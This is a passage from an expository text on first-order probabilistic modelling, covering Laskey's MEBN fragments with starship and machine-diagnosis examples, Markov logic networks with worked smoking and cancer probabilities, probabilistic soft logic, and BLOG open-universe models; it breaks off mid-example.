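The Enterprise may meet one ship or twenty, so DangerToSelf can have any number of parents. Its local distribution is therefore a function of how many substitutions satisfy the context conditions and produce each combination of parent values. Laskey calls these numbers influence counts.

Her example is the machine-diagnosis network, in which the belts and the room temperature affect the engine. Suppose machine !M1 has two intact belts and is in room !R1, where the temperature is normal, while another room, !R2, is hot. The count for "normal room, intact belt" is two, and the counts for the other three combinations are zero. The heat in !R2 has no effect because the machine isn't there. The local distribution gives the probability that the engine is working for each room temperature, normal or hot, and each possible number of intact belts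 out of the total.

In da Costa and Laskey's version of the starship example, the worst enemies are the Cardassians. If N Cardassian ships can harm the Enterprise, then

P(danger is unacceptable) = 0.90 + min(0.10, 0.025 × N)

Of the remaining probability, 80% goes to high danger and 20% to medium. Other species have similar rules, and the most hostile species within range determines which rule applies:

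| Ships able to harm the Enterprise | Unacceptable | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Cardassian | 0.925 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 2 Cardassian | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 4 or more Cardassian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 Romulan | 0.730 | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.027 |
| 2 Romulan | 0.760 | 0.144 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 10 or more Romulan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of unknown species | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
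| Friendly ships only | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Cardassian rows follow the formula, because the list printed in the paper contains arithmetic slips.

Under this rule, ten Romulan ships make unacceptable danger certain, but adding a Cardassian ship oddly lowers the probability to 0.925. Da Costa and Laskey deliberately kept the example simple, and they note that a modeller could treat a large number of Romulan ships as a sign of a coordinated attack. The language allows any function of the counts, so the modeller has to choose a sensible one.

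If a variable can have infinitely many parents, its distribution must eventually stop changing as parents are added. The Cardassian formula meets this requirement because it reaches 1 at four ships. An average over all ships might not, since each new ship could shift it.

If no substitution satisfies the context conditions, the variable gets its default distribution. For DangerToSelf, the default is Absurd with probability 1. Modellers can choose a more useful default, but Laskey warns that the same default applies whatever the reason the conditions failed. For example, if the engine fragment's default describes machines without belts, it will also apply to things that are not machines.

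### From MFrags to an MTheory

An MTheory is a set of MFrags that together define one joint probability distribution. It must meet four conditions:

- No variable is its own ancestor once the identifiers are filled in.
- Causal depth is bounded. For each variable there is some number that no chain of ancestors leading to it can exceed.
- Each variable has exactly one home MFrag, which is the fragment where it is resident.
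- If there are infinitely many MFrags, an algorithm can list them one after another and will reach each of them eventually.

Laskey proved that any set of MFrags that meets these conditions has a joint distribution consistent with all its local distributions. The third condition prevents two fragments from giving the same variable conflicting probabilities. She adds that one could relax this condition for models like noisy-or, where it may be convenient to describe each group of causes in a separate fragment.

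The first two conditions matter most when a variable depends on another instance of itself. In the starship example, the magnetic disturbance in a zone, ZoneMD(z, t), depends on the disturbance at the previous time step, the nature of the zone, and whether there is a cloaked ship in it. The probabilities for a given kind of zone are the same at every step unless a cloaked ship is present, in which case the disturbance fluctuates in a regular pattern. A series of readings can therefore reveal a ship that a single reading would not.

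A context condition requires the earlier time step to come immediately before the later one, so influence runs only forwards and there can be no cycle. The first time step, !T0, has no predecessor, so the disturbance at !T0 has an initial distribution that doesn't depend on an earlier value. The chain of earlier disturbances is three steps long for !T3 and a hundred steps long for !T100. Chains can be arbitrarily long, but each one is finite. If time had no first step, the chains would never end and the theory would break the second condition.

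MFrags like these contain general knowledge, and facts about a particular case are added as findings. A finding is a small MFrag with two nodes, one for the observed variable and one that is true if that variable has the observed value. The general MFrags stay the same, so the crew can reuse them for the next encounter.

Findings can mislead if the model leaves out how they were produced. In Laskey's example, engine overheating can damage the warning light that should report it. The absence of a report is then evidence of overheating, and a model that treats it as merely missing data will underestimate the danger. Modeling the reporting process as well corrects this error.

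### Ships that may not exist

A sensor report may come from a ship the crew know about, a new ship, or no ship at all. The modeller represents existence uncertainty by giving the supposed ship an identifier, such as !ST4, and adding a variable Exists(!ST4) that can be false.

Suppose the probability that !ST4 is real is 0.3 at first. A magnetic disturbance then appears, which has probability 0.8 if the ship is real and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule,

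P(!ST4 is real | disturbance) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

A second disturbance, if it is independent of the first given whether the ship exists, raises the probability to about 0.96.

Answers to other queries are averages weighted by these probabilities. Suppose that !ST4, if it exists, is a Cardassian ship within range, and that no other ship is a threat. After the first disturbance, the probability of unacceptable danger is then 0.77 × 0.925, or about 0.71.

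The modeller also has to decide what attributes a ship has if it doesn't exist. Laskey says the modeller can either make them all Absurd or give them the probabilities they would have if the ship were real. She suggests that being able to represent hypothetical objects makes the language suitable for counterfactual reasoning.

### Reports of unknown origin and ships with two names

When the source of a report is unknown, the model represents it as a variable whose possible values are identifiers. Suppose report !SR4 could come from !ST1 or !ST3, two ships known to be in the area, or from the new ship !ST4. The variable Subject(!SR4) then has these three possible values. Laskey and da Costa also make Exists(!ST4) false whenever the subject is !ST1 or !ST3, because the only reason to propose !ST4 was to explain the report.

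Suppose the three sources start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The report describes a Romulan ship, but !ST1 and !ST3 are both friendly. If a friendly ship produces such a report with probability 0.05 and an unknown ship does so with probability 0.4, the probability that the report came from !ST4 rises from 0.2 to 0.67. That is now also the probability that !ST4 exists.

Names work in much the same way. An ordinary name is a variable whose value is an identifier, so two names can refer to the same object. Suppose the crew use the name "Raider" for a ship that is certainly !ST1, and "Intruder" for a ship that is !ST1 with probability 0.6 and !ST3 with probability 0.4. The two names refer to the same ship with probability 0.6. If !ST1 is Romulan with probability 0.9 and !ST3 with probability 0.2, then the Intruder is Romulan with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

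Anything the crew learn about !ST1 changes the probabilities for every name that may refer to it. Only identifiers can replace the variables in an MFrag, so a ship with two names counts only once in the danger calculation.

A MEBN can represent uncertainty about types in a similar way. If an approaching object might be a starship or a comet, the answer to a query about it is a weighted average of the answers for the two types.

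### Building a network for one query

The ordinary Bayesian network built to answer one query is a situation-specific Bayesian network. Laskey's algorithm begins with the target variables, which are the ones the user asks about, and some or all of the findings. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Connect the variables in the network wherever one is a parent of another in its home MFrag.
2. Remove variables that cannot affect the answer.
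3. Set the local distributions from the home MFrags, with an approximation for parents that are not yet in the network.
4. Compute the probabilities of the targets with any standard algorithm for Bayesian networks.
5. Stop if nothing relevant is missing. Otherwise, add more parents and findings and return to step 1.

Step 2 removes variables that have no descendants among the targets and findings, because they don't affect any answer. It also removes variables that the findings make irrelevant to the targets. For example, if the crew know the nature of the zone, which ships are cloaked and the exact disturbance at !T2, then earlier disturbances don't affect the prediction for !T3. The algorithm can also remove a variable that lies on no path between a finding and a target, as long as its effect has already been averaged into the remaining probabilities.

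Da Costa and Laskey work through a small example with a query about the magnetic disturbance in zone !Z0 at !T3. The zone contains the Enterprise, which is uncloaked, and one cloaked ship. The program retrieves the home MFrag of ZoneMD and replaces z with !Z0 and t with !T3. This adds to the network the nature of the zone, the numbers of friendly and enemy ships, whether each ship is cloaked, and the disturbance at !T2. Only the disturbance at !T2 still lacks a distribution, so the program uses the same MFrag again for !T2, then for !T1 and !T0.

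The program can leave out the numbers of ships, because nothing in the query depends on them. It can also drop the cloaking variables once it has used their known values. This leaves five nodes, one for the nature of the zone and four for the disturbance at successive times.

Da Costa and Laskey's larger example has four other ships near the Enterprise, with sensor reports for two time steps. The targets are the level of danger and the captain's best response, which is to fire, retreat or do nothing. To include the response, they add an MFrag with nodes for the decision and its value, which depends on protecting the Enterprise and avoiding harm to others. The same MFrags would work for nine ships or twenty time steps.

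Building a new network for each query keeps the networks small, but the program has to start again when the query changes. *Design patterns for modeling first-order expressive Bayesian networks* (Locher, Laskey and Costa, 2020) contrasts this with the global approach used for PRMs, which grounds every variable for every object in the database. That network can be very large, but it can answer any query about those objects.

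### Two machines, one room or two

The same MFrags can produce networks with different connections, depending on the facts. Laskey shows this with two machines that have the same owner. In her theory, the owner's maintenance practices affect both the belts and the air conditioning, which affects the room temperature.

If both machines are in the same room, the network has one temperature node with arrows to both engines. An overheated engine in one machine is then evidence that the room is hot, so it raises the probability that the other engine is overheated too. If the machines are in different rooms, the network has two temperature nodes, and evidence about one engine has almost no effect on the probability that the other is overheated. A small effect remains because an overheated engine suggests that the owner neglects maintenance.

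Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a room is hot with probability 0.2, and an engine overheats with probability 0.5 in a hot room and 0.1 in a normal one. Ignoring belts and maintenance, each engine is overheated with probability 0.18. Once we know the first engine has overheated, the probability for the second rises to 0.32 if the machines share a room, and stays at 0.18 if they do not.

If nobody knows whether the machines share a room, their locations also become variables in the network, so the modeller does not have to decide in advance which network to use. If there is a 50% chance that the machines share a room, the probability for the second engine is the average of the two figures, 0.25.

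### Stopping early

Some queries need an infinite network, and many others need one too large to solve. The algorithm therefore produces an approximate answer on every round, and the user can set a rule for when to stop. If a variable has parents that are not yet in the network, the algorithm adds one parent, called a leak parent, to stand in for them. With a small probability, the leak parent switches the variable to a default distribution. If a variable has many possible values, the algorithm merges all those past a certain point in its list into one, and moves that point further along each round.

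Laskey suggests using a conflict indicator to decide whether to keep building the network. The indicator compares the probability of the findings under the current network with their probability under a much simpler model. If the findings are more probable under the simpler model, the network is probably missing something and the program should continue building it.

Reports of unknown origin cause the worst growth, since each new report can be combined with every earlier explanation. *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (Laskey, Mahoney and Wright, 2013; first presented in 2001) describes a system for working out which military units are in an area from reports of tanks, armoured carriers and trucks. The reports don't show which vehicles belong together. Five companies with about 80 vehicles in total might generate 90 reports, including false alarms. There are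 more than 2.5 million ways to choose four of those reports as a possible platoon, and more than 2.1 million ways to choose a second platoon from the rest.

Most of these combinations are very improbable. Vehicles in a platoon stay close together, so the program can ignore groups that are too spread out. A cluster of ten nearby vehicles allows only 210 possible platoons of four. This kind of selection is called hypothesis management. In the starship example, the program might leave !ST3 out of the possible sources of a report because !ST3 is too far away, even though it could logically be the source.

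In the military system, simple rules called suggestors look for patterns in the reports and propose units that might explain them. The system then builds a Bayesian network to assess each proposal. The suggestors are designed to miss few real units, even if that means a moderate number of false alarms, most of which the slower assessment removes.

When a hypothesis is wrong, the network gives the value "not relevant" to questions that depend on it. For instance, if two reports turn out to describe the same unit, there is no second unit, so its type is "not relevant". When this value becomes very probable for a unit, the program can remove that unit or merge it with a similar one.

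This approach gives up some accuracy because the program as implemented considered only one explanation for each uncertain report, apart from a false alarm. Laskey and colleagues accept this because commanders need to know how many companies there are, where they are and what they are doing, rather than which report belongs to which vehicle. The approach also depends on related evidence being close together in space and time. If a unit's vehicles are widely scattered, the first stage may never propose the unit, and the Bayesian network cannot correct that mistake.

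### Patterns for writing MFrags

How knowledge is represented affects the network. Locher and colleagues compare two ways to record which of four rooms a machine is in. The first uses a variable for the machine's location, so the network needs only one node, whose value is a room. The second uses a variable for each room's occupant, which requires four nodes and a constraint to prevent the machine from being in two rooms at once.

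A systematic search for recurring designs covered every way in which one or two kinds of variable could influence another, where each variable is an attribute, a yes-or-no relation or a function from one object to another. Of the 453 combinations, 41 seemed meaningful. Realistic examples were found for 37 of these and sorted into eight patterns.

Three of the patterns are selector patterns, in which a single variable determines which objects are relevant. In the first, a machine's location is uncertain, and the location variable selects the room whose temperature affects the engine. In the second, a machine must be in a room rented by its owner, so the owner's identity limits the possible rooms. In the third, the outcome is a relation, such as whether a given organization owns a belt. The belt's location selects a machine, and the organization owns the belt if it owns that machine.

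Three more are existential selector patterns, in which each possible influence has a yes-or-no variable that switches it on or off. In the first, each switch is paired with a single variable. For example, a student's grades depend on the abilities of only the professors who teach the student, so each professor's ability is paired with a variable for whether that professor teaches the student. In the second, a switch can control many variables. If a woman is married to a certain man, for example, the number of his children affects the probability that she has children. In the third, the evidence must match the objects in the question. For example, the number of children two people have in common affects the probability that they are married.

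The last two patterns involve only one kind of parent. One pattern changes the form of a relation, for example by turning a single variable for the cause of death into a yes-or-no variable for each possible cause. The other links an attribute to the existence of a relation.

Several of these patterns need more than influence counts. Suppose a child's mother is probably the woman married to the child's father. A count can show that one of three women is married to him, but the probabilities depend on which one. The language for local distributions must therefore be able to refer to particular parent nodes.

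Constraints can rule out most combinations of parent-node values. In Locher and colleagues' version of the mother example, there are three possible fathers and three possible mothers, and any of the men might be married to any of the women. This gives 1,536 combinations, but 1,434 of them give somebody more than one spouse. The modeller can assign the forbidden combinations an extra value, "not allowed", and add a finding that this value is false.

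Such a finding can change probabilities that the modeller meant to keep. Suppose a machine is in room 1 with probability 0.8 and in room 2 with probability 0.2. If the modeller enters these as two independent yes-or-no variables and then requires exactly one to be true, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06. Locher and colleagues cite a method for correcting the initial values. A single location variable with two possible values avoids the problem.

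## How does Markov logic attach weights to first-order formulas?

Markov logic gives every first-order formula a number called its weight. A possible world that violates a formula becomes less probable but not impossible, and the higher the weight, the less probable it becomes. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, designed the language so that a modeller can make an ordinary set of logical rules uncertain just by adding weights. Grounding the rules produces a Markov network, which, unlike a Bayesian network, has no arrows.

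### Markov networks

A Markov network is a probability model whose graph has lines instead of arrows. In place of local distributions it has factors, also called potential functions. Each factor covers a group of variables that are all linked to one another, and gives a non-negative number for each combination of their values. The probability of a complete assignment of values is the product of the factors divided by Z, the sum of these products over all possible assignments. Suppose two friends each smoke or don't smoke, and the only factor is 3 if their habits match and 1 if they differ. The four combinations score 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Z is 8. The probability is 3/8 that both smoke, 3/8 that neither does, and 1/8 for each mixed case. The numbers in a factor are not probabilities, and only the ratios between them matter.

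### Weighted formulas

A Markov logic network is a set of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), where Fᵢ is a first-order formula and wᵢ is a real number. Together with a finite list of constants, it defines a ground network with two ingredients:

- one true-or-false variable for each grounding of each predicate, such as Smokes(Anna)
- one factor for each grounding of each formula, equal to e^wᵢ if the ground formula is true and 1 if it is false

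A line connects two variables if they appear together in a ground formula. Multiplying the factors gives the probability of a possible world x:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of groundings of Fᵢ that are true in x, and exp(a) means e to the power a, with e ≈ 2.718. The sum runs over all the formulas. Z is the total of the exponential terms for all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The definition is still in use. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), for example, applies it to recognizing inputs unlike a system's training data.

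Richardson and Domingos illustrate the language with four rules about friendship and smoking:

| Rule | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of friends are friends | ∀x ∀y ∀z Friends(x, y) ∧ Friends(y, z) ⇒ Friends(x, z) | 0.7 |
| Friendless people smoke | ∀x ¬(∃y Friends(x, y)) ⇒ Smokes(x) | 2.3 |
| Smoking causes cancer | ∀x Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x) | 1.5 |
| Friends have similar smoking habits | ∀x ∀y Friends(x, y) ⇒ (Smokes(x) ⇔ Smokes(y)) | 1.1 |

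The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The formula A ⇒ B is false only if A is true and B is false.

All four rules are false as statements about everyone, but they describe real tendencies. Since e^2.3 is about 10, each friendless non-smoker makes a world about ten times less probable, other things being equal, and three make it about a thousand times less probable. In ordinary logic, a single friendless non-smoker would make the world impossible.

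For two people, Anna and Bob, the last two rules give a ground network with two variables for smoking, two for cancer and four for friendship. Friendship has four because Friends(Anna, Bob) and Friends(Bob, Anna) are separate variables and the formulas also allow people to be friends with themselves. These eight variables give 256 possible worlds. The network has six ground formulas, two from the smoking rule and four from the friendship rule. Adding a third person, Chris, gives 15 variables and 12 ground formulas, but still only two weights.

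A "there is" inside a formula becomes a list of alternatives. If Anna and Bob are the only people, ∃y Friends(Anna, y) becomes "Friends(Anna, Anna) or Friends(Anna, Bob)". *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2013) gives the example of a rule, with weight 1.3, that everyone either works for somebody or is a boss. Worlds with people who do neither remain possible, but each such person makes a world about 3.7 times less probable.

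### One person and one rule

The smallest useful example has one person, Anna, and one rule, that smoking causes cancer. Its weight is 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.48. There are four possible worlds:

| Anna smokes | Anna has cancer | Rule | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| yes | no | false | 1 | 0.07 |
| no | yes | true | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| no | no | true | 4.48 | 0.31 |

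The scores add up to Z ≈ 14.45. If Anna smokes, the probability that she has cancer is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1), or about 0.82. If she doesn't smoke, it is 0.5, because the rule is true either way.

The probability that Anna smokes is about 0.38. Without the rule, all four worlds would be equally probable and the figure would be 0.5. The rule lowers it, even without evidence about Anna, because she smokes in the only world that violates the rule, and that world becomes less probable. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) attributes this kind of effect to the undirected network, in which any part of a formula can influence any other part.

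The weight of 1.5 is the natural logarithm of the odds of a world where the formula is true against an otherwise identical world where it is false. For a smoker, those odds are 4.48 to 1, which gives the probability of 0.82. The rule itself has a higher probability of being true, 0.93, because it is also true whenever Anna doesn't smoke.

Richardson and Domingos recommend adding each predicate as a separate formula, so that its weight roughly controls how common the property is. Adding Smokes(x) with weight −0.89 lowers the probability that Anna smokes to 0.20 and leaves a smoker's chance of cancer at 0.82. A non-smoker's chance of cancer is still an implausible 0.5. Adding Cancer(x) with weight −2 lowers it to 0.12, but also lowers the smoker's chance of cancer to 0.38 and the probability of smoking to 0.11. The modeller would then have to readjust the other two weights.

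Rules about different people also interact. Suppose Anna and Bob each count the other as a friend, and the model has only the last two rules in the table of four. The friendship rule favours matching habits, whether both people smoke or neither does. It still lowers the probability that Anna smokes from 0.38 to 0.29, because the cancer rule makes it more probable that neither smokes than that both do. If we then learn that Anna smokes, the probability that Bob smokes rises to about 0.85.

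### Very large weights and contradictions

As the weight of the rule about Anna increases, the model becomes more like ordinary logic:

| Weight | P(cancer, if Anna smokes) | P(Anna smokes) | P(rule is true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.335 | 0.998 |
| without limit | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the limit, the world that violates the rule has probability zero and the other three have probability 1/3 each. More generally, Richardson and Domingos prove that if a set of formulas is consistent and all their weights grow equally without limit, the worlds that satisfy all the formulas become equally probable and every other world's probability goes to zero. A statement follows logically from the formulas exactly when its probability goes to 1.

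A modeller can also combine hard constraints with uncertain rules. A formula with infinite weight is a hard constraint, so any world that violates it has probability zero. For instance, the modeller could require friendship to be mutual while leaving the rules about smoking uncertain.

Contradictions cause much less trouble in Markov logic than in first-order logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. Thimm's *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks* uses an old example about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One rule implies that Quakers are pacifists and another that Republicans are not. If both rules have a weight of 1.85, they cancel out and the probability that Nixon is a pacifist is 0.5. If the second rule's weight were only 1, the difference of 0.85 would raise the probability to 0.70. Two contradictory hard constraints still leave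 the network without a valid probability distribution, because no world satisfies both.

Markov logic tolerates contradictions between formulas, which is useful for merging rules from different people. For their experiments, Richardson and Domingos asked four members of a computer science department to write rules about the department, such as "each student has at most one advisor". The combined set of 96 formulas was inconsistent, but a Markov logic network could still use it.

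The drawback is that contradictions can go unnoticed. Thimm points out that a model containing a formula and its negation, each with weight 10, gives the formula a probability of 0.5, and so does a model with no formulas, so the probability doesn't distinguish strong conflicting evidence from no evidence. Thimm proposes a coherence score that compares each formula's probability in the full model with the probability it would have if it were the only formula. In one version, the score is 1 minus the largest difference. On its own, each of the rules about pacifism would be true of a given person with probability 0.95, but in the full model each is true of Nixon with probability only 0.5, so the score is 0.55. Modellers can treat a low score as a signal to look for conflicts.

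### Three assumptions

The definition relies on three assumptions that keep the number of possible worlds finite. Two of them, unique names and domain closure, are the familiar assumptions of a closed universe. Markov logic adds a third, known functions, which means that the value of every function is known for every object and is one of the listed constants. A modeller can relax all three if the domain remains finite.

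To drop the unique names assumption, the modeller adds a predicate for equality, with a variable for each pair of constants. The modeller also adds formulas that state the properties of equality, such as that if x equals y and y equals z, then x equals z, and that equal objects have the same properties. The model can then give a probability that two names refer to the same object. *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI* (Domingos, Kok and colleagues, 2006) adds a rule that is useful but not logically valid, that things related to the same object are more likely to be the same. For example, two papers by the same author may be different papers, but they are more likely to be the same paper than two chosen at random.

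Domain closure is easy to drop if the number of unknown objects is known, since the modeller can simply add that many new constants. If the number is uncertain but has an upper limit, the modeller can average over the possible numbers u, as with the houses in an earthquake region:

P(F) = Σᵤ P(u) × P(F | u unknown objects)

If the values of a function are unknown, expressions such as MotherOf(Anna) become additional constants, and equality variables represent their possible values. Expressions can be nested indefinitely, as in MotherOf(MotherOf(Anna)), so the modeller must set a maximum depth. Infinite domains need a different definition.

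### Comparison with directed models

Markov logic can represent the mutual influences that create cycles in a probabilistic relational model. For example, under the friendship rule, Anna's smoking and Bob's smoking share a factor.

The modeller also needs no separate combining rule. If two rules have the same conclusion and both their conditions are true, their weights add up. Suppose a second rule links asbestos to cancer with weight 1. For a smoker exposed to asbestos, the total weight is 2.5 and the probability of cancer is 1 / (1 + e^−2.5), or about 0.92. The modeller can also encode a different way of combining causes, such as noisy-or, if the subject requires it. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Markov Logic Networks*, by Natarajan, Khot and colleagues, presents a method for translating independent causes into Markov logic.

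This freedom requires global normalization. In a Bayesian network, the probabilities in each row of a local distribution add up to 1, so adding cancer as a child of smoking leaves the probability of smoking unchanged. In Markov logic, Z covers all the formulas and all the worlds at once, which is why a rule about cancer made Anna less likely to smoke. For the same reason, adding people to the domain can change the probabilities for those already in it.

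Global normalization also makes it hard for experts to choose weights. Pápai, Ghosh and Kautz note in *Combining Subjective Probabilities and Data in Training Markov Logic Networks* that one usually cannot relate a formula's weight to its probability without considering the other weights. In Thimm's example, a general rule has weight 2, which alone would give a probability of 0.88, and an exception for one object has weight −5, which alone would give 0.007. The weights add up to −3, so the object's actual probability is 0.047. Richardson and Domingos suggest that experts give a probability for each formula and let a learning algorithm find weights that reproduce all the probabilities.

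Even then, an expert can give the wrong probability. Fisseler (2008), in *Toward Markov Logic with Conditional Probabilities*, gives the example of a rule that a person susceptible to colds has one with probability 0.1. The formula Susceptible(x) ⇒ Cold(x) is also true of everyone who is not susceptible, so if the formula has probability 0.1, then 90% of people must be susceptible and have no cold, which is not what the expert meant. Fisseler constructed a set of 100 people for each interpretation and learned weights from each set. Under the weights learned from the wrong interpretation, a susceptible person had a cold with probability 0.011, compared with 0.0997 under the weights learned from the right one. Fisseler therefore proposes a version of Markov logic in which experts enter conditional probabilities directly.

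### Rewriting a Bayesian network

Any Bayesian network with finitely many discrete variables can become a Markov logic network. The modeller writes one formula for each entry in each local distribution, and the weight is the natural logarithm of that entry. The alarm model needs twelve formulas, including these:

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| Burglary(h) | ln 0.003 ≈ −5.81 |
| ¬Earthquake(r) | ln 0.998 ≈ −0.002 |
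| Burglary(h) ∧ ¬Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)) ∧ Alarm(h) | ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 |
| Burglary(h) ∧ ¬Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)) ∧ ¬Alarm(h) | ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 |

In a world with one house, a burglary, no earthquake and a ringing alarm, the first three formulas are true and the other nine are false. The weights of the true formulas add up to about −6.03, and e^−6.03 is about 0.0024, the same probability as in the Bayesian network. Z is 1 because the products add up to 1 over all worlds. A zero entry in a probability table becomes a hard constraint.

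The weights still make Burglary and Earthquake independent, but the graph no longer shows this, because the two appear in the same formulas and a line now connects them.

Probabilistic relational models translate the same way, with added hard constraints that give each attribute exactly one value. Domingos and Lowd (2019) therefore stress in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* that global normalization is optional. A modeller who wants the probability of smoking to stay fixed can use locally normalized weights, as in this translation, but must then supply complete local distributions and avoid cycles.

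### Relational Markov networks and probabilistic soft logic

Relational Markov networks are an earlier undirected language that uses database queries instead of logical formulas. In *Discriminative Probabilistic Models for Relational Data*, a paper from 2002, Taskar, Abbeel and Koller (2013) developed them to classify web pages. One query selects every pair of linked pages, and the model attaches the same factor to the categories of each pair. The factor can represent a tendency for linked pages to have related topics, even if the links form a cycle. Another query selects pages that share a linking page. The model gives the probabilities of the categories given the words and links, so it does not have to model how the words arise. Richardson and Domingos describe Markov logic as a generalization because it also allows uncertainty about the links. Markov logic can also need fewer parameters.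 In a relational Markov network, a factor over three pages with five possible categories has 125 entries, while a modeller using Markov logic can write only the formulas that seem important.

Probabilistic soft logic keeps the weighted rules but lets truth values range from 0 to 1, which suits matters of degree such as how similar two people are. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) defines "A and B" as max(A + B − 1, 0), "A or B" as min(A + B, 1) and "not A" as 1 − A. A rule A ⇒ B is fully satisfied if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise its distance from satisfaction is A − B. For example, if Anna and Bob are friends to degree 0.9 and Bob and Chris to degree 0.8, the statement that both pairs are friends is true to degree 0.7. If Anna and Chris are friends only to degree 0.5, the rule that friends of friends are friends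 is 0.2 short of satisfaction. The probability density of a world is proportional to exp(−Σ w × d), where w is each ground rule's weight and d is its distance from satisfaction, optionally squared. Finding the most probable world is then a convex optimization problem, in which any local optimum is also the best overall, whereas in Markov logic it is NP-hard. But Domingos and Lowd point out that in probabilistic soft logic, many weak pieces of evidence don't add up to strong evidence. If ten rules support the same conclusion and each has a condition that is true to degree 0.3, a conclusion of 0.3 fully satisfies all ten. In Markov logic, ten rules with weight 0.3 and true conditions would add up to a weight of 3, or a probability of 0.95.

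## How can a model reason about objects it has not been told of?

In an open-universe model, different possible worlds can contain different objects. The model therefore doesn't need a complete list of objects, and new data can change the probability that a particular kind of object exists.

Such models suit data that come without object names. Camera pixels, radar blips and the text of a bibliography don't include identifiers for the objects they represent. Russell writes that real objects rarely "preannounce their existence like the cast of a play". Without identifiers, a system can mistake one object for many. CiteSeer, an early search engine for scientific papers, once listed more than 100 different AI textbooks by Russell and Peter Norvig from around 1995. *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, by Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, reports that these came from roughly 1,000 citations.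 Some objects produce no data of their own at first. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from observations of Uranus.

### Statements that create objects

Bayesian logic (BLOG) describes a process that builds a possible world step by step. An ordinary Bayesian network also works as such a process, since one can choose a value for each variable after choosing its parents' values. BLOG adds steps that create new objects. A model consists mainly of these parts:

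- Type declarations name the kinds of object, such as regions and houses.
- Guaranteed objects exist in every possible world, and no two of them are the same.
- Dependency statements are templates that give the local distributions of properties and relations.
- Number statements give a distribution for how many objects of a type to add.
- Origin functions connect an object to whatever generated it.

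Russell turns the alarm example into an open-universe model by adding two number statements to the three templates. Leaving out the declarations, the model is:

```
#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3)
#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4)
Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002)
Burglary(h)   ~ Bernoulli(0.003)
Alarm(h)      ~ Table(Burglary(h), Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)))
```

The first line creates one, two or three regions with equal probability. The second gives each region between zero and four houses, and FaultRegion is now an origin function.

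This small model has 317,680,374 possible worlds with non-zero probability. Each house has four states, because there may or may not be a burglary and the alarm may or may not ring. A region with zero to four houses therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 arrangements of houses. Each region also may or may not have an earthquake, which doubles the count to 682. The total for one, two or three regions is 682 + 682² + 682³.

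In one of these worlds, there are two regions with one house each, no earthquakes, and a burglary only in the second region. Russell multiplies the probabilities of these choices:

1/3 × 0.998² × 0.2² × 0.997 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0000397

This product does not include the alarms. If only the burgled house's alarm rings, multiplying by two more factors, 0.99 and 0.8, lowers the probability to about 0.0000315.

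The model can also handle a case that the ordinary network could not, in which someone hears two alarms without knowing how many other houses there are. If exactly two alarms are ringing in a single region with zero to four houses, the probability of an earthquake is about 52%. The same evidence raises the probability that the region has four houses from 20% to 51%, since more houses allow more pairs of alarms.

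### Why every object records its origin

In BLOG, the identity of the third house in the second region includes both of those numbers, so exactly one sequence of choices can generate each world.

Suppose there are two regions and one house. Either the first region has the house and the second has none, or the reverse, and each outcome has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a world did not record the house's region, both outcomes would lead to the same world, and finding its probability would mean identifying every such outcome and adding up their probabilities. Recording the region as the house's origin makes these two different worlds, and the probability of each is a single product.

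Origin functions also allow objects to generate other objects. Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, uses radar as an example, slightly simplified here:

```
#Aircraft ~ NumAircraftPrior()
State(a, t)
    if t = 0 then ~ InitState()
    else ~ StateTransition(State(a, t - 1))
#Blip(Source = a, Time = t) ~ Detection(State(a, t))
#Blip(Time = t) ~ NumFalseAlarms()
```

State(a, t) is the position and velocity of aircraft a at time t. Under the first statement about blips, each aircraft may produce a blip at each time step, with a probability that depends on its state. The second adds false alarms, which are blips with no source. Because the number of blips depends on where the aircraft are, the model can't fix the set of objects before assigning their properties. A world may contain an aircraft that has produced no blips, so one can ask for the probability that an undetected aircraft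 is in the area.

A number statement need not set an upper limit on the number of objects. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the probability of exactly k objects is e^−μ μᵏ / k!, which is positive for every whole number k. The model then has infinitely many possible worlds and an infinite ground network. Milch and colleagues showed that a BLOG model still defines exactly one probability distribution if, roughly, its dependencies contain no cycles and no infinite chains of ancestors. No algorithm can check this for every model, but Russell notes that simple tests of a model's form can confirm it for some. Milch's formal results cover only discrete variables, although the BLOG software also accepts continuous ones, such as an aircraft's position.

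### One ball or two?

An urn contains one ball or two, with equal probability. Each ball is blue or green, also with equal probability. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour without error, puts it back and draws again. The model has four statements:

```
#Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 2)
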